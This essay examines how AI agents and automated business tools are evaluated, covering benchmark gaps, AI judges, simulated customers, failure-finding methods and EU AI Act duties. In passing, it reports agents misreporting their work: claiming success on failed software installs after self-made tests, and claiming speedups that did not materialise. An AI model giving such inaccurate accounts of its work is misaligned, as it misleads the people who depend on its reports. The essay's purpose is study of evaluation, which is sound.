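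Reviewers disagree about good code, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Acceptance was about 35 percentage points below the automatic score before this adjustment and about 24 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests in about 58% of attempts on average, and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of attempts.

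The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke unrelated parts of the program. Some didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests meant to check for that. Only the last group shows that the tests failed to do what they were designed to do. SWE-bench's definition of success never included readable code, though readability matters to a maintainer who has to change the code later.

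The researchers do not claim to have found a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments on a first version and revise it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the leading models, so the gap may have shrunk. Part of the set-up favoured the agents, though, because the researchers told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The study is better evidence about how to read a benchmark score than about how good current agents are.

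A maintainer's approval is itself a proxy outcome. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents' attempts to make software faster. They re-ran 30 changes that maintainers had merged and found that 18 delivered the speedup the agent claimed. Three made the software faster, but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The researchers selected only merged changes that also modified the tests, so the proportions may differ for other changes.

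Across the full set of 1,262 changes, acceptance rose with the agent's track record in the project, while the kind of problem and the presence of tests made no detectable difference. Maintainers may trust an agent whose earlier work caused no trouble. That is a reasonable way to save time, but it would make the merge rate partly a measure of reputation. A company that replaced its automatic tests with human approval would catch ugly code but could still miss a claimed speed-up that doesn't improve performance.

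### Suites that deployers build themselves

A deployer's staff can write a test suite using knowledge of their work that no supplier has, but they still have to guess how the agent will fail. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports on a four-month pilot in which three engineering teams tested agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. After the first month, 34% of the customer-service agent's failures were of a kind the team's original metrics didn't capture. The agent had called the right tool but made up one of the details it entered. A made-up account number, for instance, can have the correct number of digits. Guo and colleagues conclude that teams should list failures before choosing their metrics.

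Where a team puts its checks also matters. In 150 test cases, human experts marked 195 steps as failures. An AI judge that looked only at the final answer caught 41% of them. It caught 67% when it examined every step separately, and 89% when it also considered how errors pass from one step to the next. The 41% figure understates how well final checks protect the customer, since a later step sometimes repairs an earlier mistake. But some mistakes, such as opening another customer's file, matter even if the final answer is right.

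*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a general-purpose check can miss. In each of its 51 tasks, an agent must install the software behind a scientific paper on an empty computer. A general check then searches the logs for crashes, missing components and similar errors, while a task-specific check looks for the results that an experiment from the paper should produce. *DeployBench* is a research benchmark and not a company's own suite, but a company that wants one check for many different jobs faces the same choice between general and task-specific checks.

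Five models made 255 attempts, of which 181 failed. In 99 of the failures (54.7%), the software passed the general check and failed only the specific one. With the general check alone, the researchers would have counted 173 successes instead of 74, and more than half of the 173 would have been false.

The agents' own tests had a similar weakness. In 60 of the failed attempts, the agent decided it had finished and reported success. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. It wrote a miniature model, ran the method on it and saw no errors. The paper's experiment needed another software library, which the miniature model didn't use and the agent hadn't installed. The agent had based its test on the same mistaken idea of what the task required, so the test didn't detect the missing library.

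### AI judges and their rubrics

Many suites now use a language model as a judge. It can read a whole conversation and detect an insult or an invented fact that nobody had written a rule about. When Guo and colleagues replaced their AI judge with hand-written rules, the share of failing steps that the system caught dropped from 89% to 62%.

However, the judge needs instructions, and the suite's designers often write them. Guo and colleagues' rubric for choosing a tool gives the highest mark for the "best available tool for the subtask". Suppose the manufacturing firm's invoice tool were an agent that could search the database but not the paper folder. A judge using this rubric would give it full marks for looking up the "received" entry. A more capable judge would do the same unless someone told it about the folder.

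Guo and colleagues examined 156 steps on which the AI judge and the human experts disagreed. In 31% of them, the humans had relied on knowledge that wasn't in the log. That is about 48 of the 987 steps the experts rated, so the problem was uncommon in these three workflows. It would be more common where staff keep more of what they know outside the computer.

An AI judge can make the same mistakes as a fixed check. WebArena, a suite of tasks on websites, includes some questions with no answer. Zhu and colleagues found that its AI judge accepted an empty reply to these as correct, so an agent that does nothing gets credit, as in τ-bench.

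In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and then rate the conversation. They compared these ratings with GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations and with a fixed check. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than the participants' by 55% of the rating scale, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

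The fixed check's results had little relation to the participants' judgments. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successes, and 33% of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. The check may still have been right, because customers can't see the database and may be delighted with a refund that the company's rules forbid. But it accepts only one final state, even when another would have suited the customer just as well. An airline that wants to know whether its agent follows the rules and whether its passengers are happy needs to measure the two separately.

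### Simulated users

A language model that plays the customer can respond to whatever the agent says, which a fixed list of questions can't do. It also costs little enough to run thousands of times. But the designers write its script, which usually includes a goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it can't lose interest and leave.

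Zhou and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer. Simulated customers also tend to give their name, order number and date of purchase all at once, so the agent needs to ask for less. The agent succeeded less often with a few models trained specially to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

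The choice of simulator can change an agent's score. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference large enough to reorder many leaderboards.

The conversations also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They held the agent responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the customer for 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A supplier that studied only simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests and see fewer of the misunderstandings that dominate with real customers. A shop might object to the label "customer error", since handling people who misread the agent's questions is part of the agent's job.

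Their study also found that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. Some of this may be a statistical artefact. The researchers measured difficulty by running each task five times with a simulated customer, and the "hardest" tasks were those that failed every time. Some of these probably failed by chance and would have succeeded more often in any new set of runs, whether the customers were real or simulated.

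Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who had their own money at stake. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the first part of a real conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and had another model classify both that message and the real one. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages showed almost exactly the right level of interest. For those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The customer seemed to be considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. A supplier that tested sales tactics this way would conclude that pressure works better than it does.

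Not all simulators are too agreeable, though. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested newer models on logs of people's conversations with AI assistants. The test looks at the message right after the assistant has clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user believes. The table shows how often that message disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's own view.

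| Who writes the next message | After the assistant disagrees | After the assistant agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators argued more than real people did. GPT-6 Luna argued equally often whether or not the assistant had agreed with it, apparently because it was checking facts. After the assistant disagreed, Luna disputed 21% of the positions that an AI judge considered correct and 49% of those it considered incorrect. Real users disputed 19% and 24%. Luna sometimes corrected the opinion of the person it was supposed to be playing. A simulated customer that already knows the right answer is a poor test of how an agent will serve real customers who don't know it. The exact percentages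 are somewhat uncertain, because AI models did all the labelling and the Claude models covered only 200 conversations.

Better instructions have had mixed results. When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, it became less keen on average, but it also understated eventual buyers' interest. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect their findings about real customers. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

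Some researchers build simulated users that are deliberately manipulative or insistent, according to *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026). These can expose weaknesses that polite ones wouldn't, but only through bad behaviour that a designer has thought of. Training simulators on real conversations may work better. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports good results from small models trained to imitate real customers, while conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played the customer from written instructions scored very low for realism. A company could train a simulator on its own chat logs, although the logs would leave out customers who never got in touch.

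### Real projects with a professional's work as the standard

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by giving AI agents real freelance projects that somebody paid for. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators consider the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

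This design makes a high score much harder to dismiss. Paying clients, rather than benchmark designers, defined the work. Comparing an agent's output with a finished professional product can also capture qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric, and an agent that delivers nothing will fail. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year is therefore strong evidence that agents have become much better at producing the kind of work people buy.

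It is weaker evidence about work inside a company. A client who hires a freelancer has to describe the job clearly enough for a stranger to follow, and so does part of the framing before the agent starts. Much office work is never described this way. If the manufacturing firm had written a project description for paying its invoices, it would probably have left out the paper folder, for the same reason nobody mentioned the folder to the supplier.

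The freelance professional's work is also an imperfect standard. If the freelancer misunderstood what the client needed, an agent can match the result by misunderstanding it in the same way. Evaluators who compare two finished products also can't tell how either would have held up in use. An agent's spreadsheet may look as good as the freelancer's on delivery but give wrong totals when the client adds the next month's sales.

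The index also averages over many kinds of project. An agent could reach 41.3% by succeeding at about four in ten projects of every kind, or by doing nearly all of some kinds well and failing at the rest. A company that only buys product animations would need the figure for animations, which could be much higher or lower.

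## Ways to find failures outside the supplier's framing

A company that wants a success rate for its own work has to measure it on its own cases, using facts that the supplier's record may not contain. A new check on existing data is enough if the blindness is what Bajaj calls incidental, but structural blindness requires someone to gather new information, for example by opening the folder, asking the customer or watching the warehouse staff unload a lorry. Most of the methods for doing this are older than AI and come from auditing, ecology and safety engineering. Any of them can still reproduce the supplier's framing, typically because the people using them borrow the supplier's list of cases or its definition of an error.

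### Random checks against the facts

Often the cheapest method is to pick some cases at random and find out what really happened. Suppose a share *p* of cases fail unnoticed. Each random case is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the firm accepts a chance *d* of finding no failure, it needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *d*. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

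*n* ≥ ln(*d*) / ln(1 − *p*).

The table uses *d* = 0.05 and assumes that each check takes ten minutes.

| Failure rate | Checks needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 6 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |

At the manufacturing firm, where 8% of deliveries are short, a clerk with the paper folder would probably find the problem within a day. Estimating the rate takes longer. Even if 200 checks turn up 16 shortfalls, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 5% to 13%. A clean result can also mislead, because 36 random checks would find nothing 70% of the time if the failure rate were 1%.

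The formula assumes that the person checking always recognises a failure. If they recognise only a share *s* of failures, *p* becomes *s* × *p*. At the 8% rate, a checker who spots half of the failures needs 74 checks. A clerk who checks an invoice by reopening the same three documents has an *s* of zero, so no number of checks is enough.

The list the firm samples from matters as much. A sample of invoices that the tool processed leaves out the ones its eligibility filter rejected, just as a sample of accepted photographs would have left out the patients the Thai clinics sent elsewhere. The firm would do better to sample from the delivery notes.

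A good clue about where failures occur reduces the number of checks needed. If 30% of large orders arrive short, nine checks of large orders will probably find a short one, although they provide no information about small orders. Random checks also find failures, such as the extra missed cases in the diabetic retinopathy study.

### Several routes to the same failure

An organisation can also look for one kind of failure in several ways at once. *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* (Borges-Sa, Giglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that looked for sepsis in six ways at Son Llàtzer, a 450-bed hospital in Palma de Mallorca.

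| Route | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Automatic alert on signs of inflammation and 11 laboratory abnormalities | Staff take and record the measurements |
| Automatic alert on physical deterioration | Staff take and record the measurements |
| Suspicion of sepsis in the patient's notes | A clinician suspects it |
| Direct call to the sepsis unit | A doctor suspects it |
| Positive culture | A clinician orders the culture |
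| Screening of every intensive-care admission | The patient reaches intensive care |

Specialists from the hospital's sepsis unit reviewed each case within hours, whichever route picked out the patient. From 2014 to 2018 they confirmed sepsis in 11,864 of 218,715 episodes of care, or 5.4%. This count doesn't depend on billing codes, which identified less than a third of severe sepsis cases in the German study.

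Borges-Sa and colleagues call the routes independent, but the right-hand column suggests they are only partly independent. Three routes start with a clinician's decision and two with recorded measurements. If nobody suspects sepsis in a patient on an ordinary ward and the measurements look unremarkable, all six routes will probably miss it. The specialists also applied one definition to every case, which required signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. A patient who didn't meet it wasn't counted, however many routes had flagged them. The paper's main text doesn't break down the cases by route, so it can't show which routes were worth using.

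Some evidence suggests that the routes made up for each other's weaknesses. Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026), in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, divided the same patients by department. The standard signs of inflammation had an AUROC of 0.87 in the emergency department but only 0.57 in critical care, where most patients are very ill anyway. An alert that relied on those signs would perform close to chance in critical care, but the hospital screened everybody there.

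The hospital and its partners then trained an AI model on the confirmed cases and reported an AUROC of 0.95. Any sepsis that all six routes missed counts as "no sepsis" in both the training data and the test, so these cases can't be detected from the AUROC. The rate of false alarms is also unclear. The paper's stated share of sepsis in the test data is about 5.4%, but the figures in its results table work out to 20%. With the reported sensitivity and specificity, about 59% of alerts would be correct if the share were 20%, and 25% if it were 5.4%.

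### Estimating what every route missed

If two routes overlap, the overlap can be used to estimate how many failures neither of them found. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. Suppose an AI tool's dashboard reveals 60 errors in a month, complaints reveal 50, and 30 errors appear on both lists. The dashboard caught 30 of the 50 errors that people complained about, or 60%. If it catches the same share of all errors, the total is

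60 / 0.6 = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

The two lists together contain 80 different errors, so about 20 more are missing from both.

Suppose the tool also made 200 errors that neither the dashboard nor customers can detect. The true total is then 300, but the three counts are still 60, 50 and 30, so the estimate is still 100. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 84 to 116, also misses the true total, because it accounts for random variation but not for errors that can't appear on either list.

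Milder versions of this problem are common, because some errors are easier to find than others by any route. Suppose each route finds 80% of 50 large errors and 20% of 50 small ones. Each route then finds 50 errors, with 34 in common, and the estimate is about 74 instead of 100. The estimate can also be too high. If clerks correct most of the errors on the dashboard before customers notice them, few errors will appear on both lists, and the small overlap will inflate the estimate.

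A third route lets the firm test whether two of the routes tend to find the same errors, but it doesn't reveal errors that all three miss. Checking a random sample of cases can reveal those errors. For a tool that handles 5,000 cases a month, checking 200 at random would find about four errors if there were 100 in total and about 12 if there were 300. The person checking must again be able to recognise the kind of error that the routes miss.

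### Comparing the logged process with the assumed one

Many business systems keep an event log, in which each row gives a case number, a step and a time. Process mining, a field that Wil van der Aalst did much to establish, uses these logs to reconstruct how work proceeds. In conformance checking, a branch of process mining, an analyst compares the log with a model of how the process should go. A buyer could use the supplier's description as the model.

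Suppose the invoice tool's supplier assumes five steps in a fixed order: order, received entry, invoice, match and payment. The table shows 100 invoices from before the firm bought the tool.

| Steps in the log | Invoices | Corrections per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Order, received, invoice, match, payment | 75 | 0 |
| Order, invoice, received, match, payment | 12 | 2 |
| Order, received, invoice, payment | 5 | 1 |
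| Order, received, invoice, match, refusal | 8 | 2 |

A correction is a step that the analyst has to delete or insert to make the case fit the model. The fitness of the log is

1 − (corrections needed) / (largest possible number of corrections),

where the largest possible number comes from deleting every logged step and inserting every step of the model. Here that is 1 − 45/995, or 95.5%.

The eight refusals are more useful than the score because an analyst who asks the clerks why they refused to pay when the documents matched will learn about the paper folder. But a manager who takes the supplier's model as the correct process might tell the clerks to stop refusing instead of asking why.

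Once the tool is running, it pays those eight invoices too. They now fit the model perfectly, so the fitness rises to 97.1% just as the overpayments begin. The log never recorded the clerks' visits to the folder, so it can't show that the visits have stopped. It may contain an indirect trace, since the time between match and payment used to be longer, but somebody would have to wonder what the clerks had been doing in that time.

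The method takes little effort if the logs are in good order, and it can find problems that other checks on the same data have missed. In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs as an Analytical Procedure in Auditing*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) used it on a large bank's purchasing data. They found payments without approval and cases where one person had done steps that the rules assign to different people. The bank's internal auditors had missed these when they examined the same data with conventional methods, an example of what Bajaj would call incidental blindness.

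### Watching people work

Going to where the work happens makes it easier to find steps that nobody logs. Someone who follows one order from the lorry to the payment will see a warehouse worker write the shortfall on the delivery note. Beede and colleagues learned about the poor light and the edited photographs by visiting the Thai eye clinics.

Observation can reveal far more errors than records do. *Comparison of Methods for Detecting Medication Errors in 36 Hospitals and Skilled-Nursing Facilities* (Flynn, Barker and colleagues, 2002) tested three methods on the same 2,556 doses. A research pharmacist confirmed 457 errors. Observers who watched nurses give the drugs found 300 of them, a review of patients' charts found 17, and incident reports revealed one. A hospital that relied on incident reports would have put its error rate at 0.04% instead of about 18%.

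The main drawback of observation is that it takes skilled people's time, which makes it a poor way to find rare failures. An observer has to watch 299 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in 1% of them. People may also work more carefully while someone is watching. An observer with a checklist from the supplier will tend to record the supplier's categories, so it helps to ask open questions, such as what staff do when a delivery doesn't match the order.

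### Silent running

In silent running, the system processes live cases, but the people doing the work don't see its output. They keep making their own decisions, which can then be compared with the system's. If the invoice tool had run silently for a month, it would have approved about 400 invoices that clerks refused to pay. This comparison is possible only while the clerks still use the folder, so the weeks before the switch are particularly valuable.

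*The Silent Trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the share with an obstruction on each side, and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. No clinician saw the bad predictions, so they harmed no patients. Hidden output also can't influence the outcomes used to judge it, which was the advantage of hiding it at Mass General Brigham.

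But silent running can't show how people will respond to the output. It wouldn't have revealed that nurses would retake rejected photographs, or that reviewers would stop paying attention once the system was usually right. It also delays the benefits of a good system, because staff keep doing the work the old way. And the result depends on which outcome the evaluator chooses. If the firm had scored the tool's silent decisions by whether the three documents agreed, the 400 refusals would have looked like the clerks' mistakes. After the switch, a firm can keep part of the comparison by sending a small random share of cases through the old process.

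### Listing the assumptions before one fails

Hazard analysis can start from a design, whereas the methods so far need failures, or at least cases, to examine. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. Next, they diagram who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback each controller gets. Then they consider four ways each control action could be unsafe.

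| How an action can be unsafe | Example for the invoice tool |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The tool doesn't pay for a complete delivery |
| It happens when it does harm | The tool pays in full although part of the order is missing |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool pays before the second lorry arrives |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The tool keeps holding a seller's invoices after a dispute has ended |

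Finally, the analysts work out how each case could happen. The tool would pay for a missing pallet if the "received" entry wrongly showed that it had arrived, so they have to find out who makes the entry, when, and on what evidence. These questions lead them to look at the warehouse even if no one has found an overpayment.

Leveson describes an early use of the method on a US missile defence system, shortly before the military planned to deploy it. The analysis found so many ways the system could launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment had to wait six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. The example is impressive, but it comes from the method's inventor and doesn't show how often an ordinary company would benefit as much.

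The analysis takes skilled people weeks or months, and it produces a long list without probabilities. The results also depend on who takes part. A team of the supplier's engineers may well write "goods received" in the diagram and move on, while a warehouse worker would object. The team also still has to check the assumptions it writes down. Boeing had written down its assumptions about pilots, but tested them without the other alarms that the accident crews faced.

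A firm can turn some of its list into monitors. In 2024, Leest and colleagues proposed that engineers interview marketing, product and data staff about events that could make a model wrong. For each event, the staff describe how it would change the model's inputs, how sure they are, how long it would last and what to do about it. They might expect a campaign aimed at young people to bring the average customer age to 18, give or take a year. When a monitor detects a change in the inputs, the software calculates how well each event explains the new data. If two events seemed equally likely beforehand, and the data is ten times as probable under one of them, that one is now about 91% likely.

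This could help an engineer on call for a model that another team built, by adding local knowledge to an otherwise ambiguous alarm. Leest and colleagues have tested the identification step only on simulated events, where precise expert estimates worked best and vague ones could still work if the experts admitted their uncertainty. The comparison starts only after the inputs have changed, so it can't help with short deliveries that don't change the inputs.

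### What the EU AI Act requires

These methods will do little good if nobody has to use them. The EU AI Act requires both suppliers and deployers to monitor "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and medical care. Deployers have their own duties partly because performance needs to be monitored "in a real-life setting", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 91*. Yet their main duty depends on the supplier's description, because they must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The supplier writes those instructions and defines the system's intended purpose, so a deployer could follow them faithfully and check only what the supplier thought of.

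Other provisions reach further.

| Provision | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(4) | Deployers who control the input data make sure it is relevant and representative enough | They judge this by the intended purpose |
| Article 26(5) | If use according to the instructions may still create a risk, deployers tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use | They need a reason to suspect the risk |
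| Article 26(6) | Deployers keep automatic logs for at least six months | The logs contain only what the system records |
| Article 27 | Public bodies and some other deployers assess effects on fundamental rights, and describe their own process | It covers only some deployers |
| Article 72 | Suppliers collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | They check it against the Act's own requirements |

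Article 26(5) matters most here because it recognises that a system can be dangerous even when the deployer uses it as instructed. But it doesn't require anyone to look for such a danger with random checks or observation. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for human oversight, so they can do more than the instructions ask.

Under Article 72, the supplier's data may come from deployers or from "other sources" (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). A supplier could use complaints, site visits or published studies, but it could also ask its customers for the same dashboard figures it already has.

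A July 2026 amendment creates a new duty when another company becomes the legal provider, for instance by adapting a system for a high-risk use. The original supplier must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty doesn't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier also can't tell the company about failures it hasn't discovered.

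The same amendment postponed most of the duties. The dates in the table come from the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on suppliers' monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, including Articles 26 and 27 |
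| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for systems that public authorities use, including older ones |

As of December 2026, deployers don't yet have a legal duty under Article 26. Article 72 belongs to a chapter that the law didn't postpone, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force since 2 August 2026 for suppliers of AI in regulated products. But it requires them to check their systems against requirements that don't apply until 2028, so it probably has little practical effect for now.

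The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on suppliers' quality management, according to the latest update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption doesn't cover systems intended for public authorities. A change in the customer's process, such as a warehouse starting to make its entries early, isn't a design change. The duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice tool anyway, because paying a company's bills isn't a listed high-risk use.

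The supplier's description can affect whether a system in a regulated product counts as high-risk. Under the amending law, a part has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But a part also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the supplier calls it.

### When compliance reports become a league table

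Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* against using legally required reports to compare systems. Their example is self-driving cars. California has required companies that test these cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated driving ends and a person takes over. The state describes the reports as records of each company's own activity, not as comparisons between companies.

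An invented example shows what can go wrong with a ranking. Two companies each drive 100,000 miles.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban driving | 8 disengagements in 80,000 miles | 1 in 20,000 miles |
| City driving | 20 disengagements in 20,000 miles | 40 in 80,000 miles |
| Total | 28 | 41 |

Company B has half of Company A's rate on both kinds of road, but it has more disengagements in total because it does most of its testing in the city. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will also look worse than one that tells them to wait, although the cautious instruction is safer. The California reports have left out private tracks, simulation and driving in other states, and California has since changed its reporting rules.

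Federal crash reports have different gaps. Companies must report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator, but a company whose cars automatically send it crash data will report more of them than one that learns of crashes only when drivers call. Early reports may be wrong, and several may describe the same crash. The reports also omit mileage, so a large fleet can look more dangerous than a small one.

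Lin and colleagues still see uses for the data. A regulator that wants to know about a new kind of crash needs such reports, and California's regulator could act against Waymo because it knew about the individual incursions into closed lanes. A comparison needs more than these reports. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator starts with the claim and then specifies what has to be true for the data to support it. The contract covers the ability in question, the number of chances to fail, the conditions, how events enter the data, and who controls access to the data.

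Theirs is a position paper with no new data, and they say the contract is only a concept so far. But the argument seems right, and it will apply to incident reports under the EU AI Act. Suppose two suppliers sell equally good medical systems. One supplier's customers check random cases and report what they find, while the other's wait for complaints. The first supplier will have more incidents on file, and a buyer who chooses the second for its clean record will be choosing the system whose failures are harder to see.

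### What the supplier can see and one site can't

Lin and colleagues also note that it is difficult to leave the supplier out, because the company that runs a system often holds the only complete figures on use, conditions and failures. An early study of Waymo's crashes could calculate rates over 7.14 million driverless miles because it used the company's own mileage data. Holding the data also gives the company influence over the definitions and the comparison group. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping such companies involved and making their methods open enough for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

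The supplier's greatest advantage is the number of cases it sees. Suppose a software fault corrupts one invoice in 50,000. The manufacturing firm handles 60,000 a year, so it will see the fault about once a year and probably treat it as a typing error. To have a 95% chance of finding one instance through random checks, the firm would have to check about 150,000 invoices, or two and a half years' worth. A supplier with 200 customers of this size processes a million invoices a month and will encounter the fault about 20 times a month. If the supplier can recognise the fault, it can fix the software for every customer, including those who never noticed.

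However, pooling can hide a problem that affects one site. The firm's 400 short deliveries a month are 8% of its own invoices but 0.04% of the supplier's million invoices. This can happen even within one hospital, as in the Spanish data. Across all patients, Borges-Sa and colleagues found no significant difference between those with and without sepsis on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, but they found a significant difference in eight of nine departments. Their model's AUROC was 0.95 for the whole hospital, 0.975 in the emergency department and 0.857 in critical care. A supplier therefore needs to compare sites as well as pool their data.

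That comparison can reveal a misfit that the firm itself would never notice. Suppose the "received" entry comes a median of nine days after the order at most firms, but five days at this one. The firm's own monitor treats five days as normal, but the supplier can see that the firm is unusual and phone to ask why. The call matters because the figures don't show whether the entries are wrong or the firm has faster sellers.

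The supplier may also be right that the customer should change. Early entries cause problems outside the invoice tool, because the sales team can promise goods that never arrived and the annual count finds less stock than the records show. The supplier has seen hundreds of warehouses and may know a better way to record part-deliveries. A hospital has a similar choice if its laboratory is too slow to give the sepsis model a blood count within an hour, and a faster laboratory would help patients with or without the model.

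But the local habit usually exists for a reason. If the supplier tells staff to wait for the whole order, the sales team no longer learns right away that stock has arrived, and staff may go back to making early entries within weeks. Staff could instead record the quantity received each time, which would work for both the sales team and the tool, provided the tool compares quantities before it pays. A month later, the firm could check 36 random deliveries against the paper notes before it throws the folder away.
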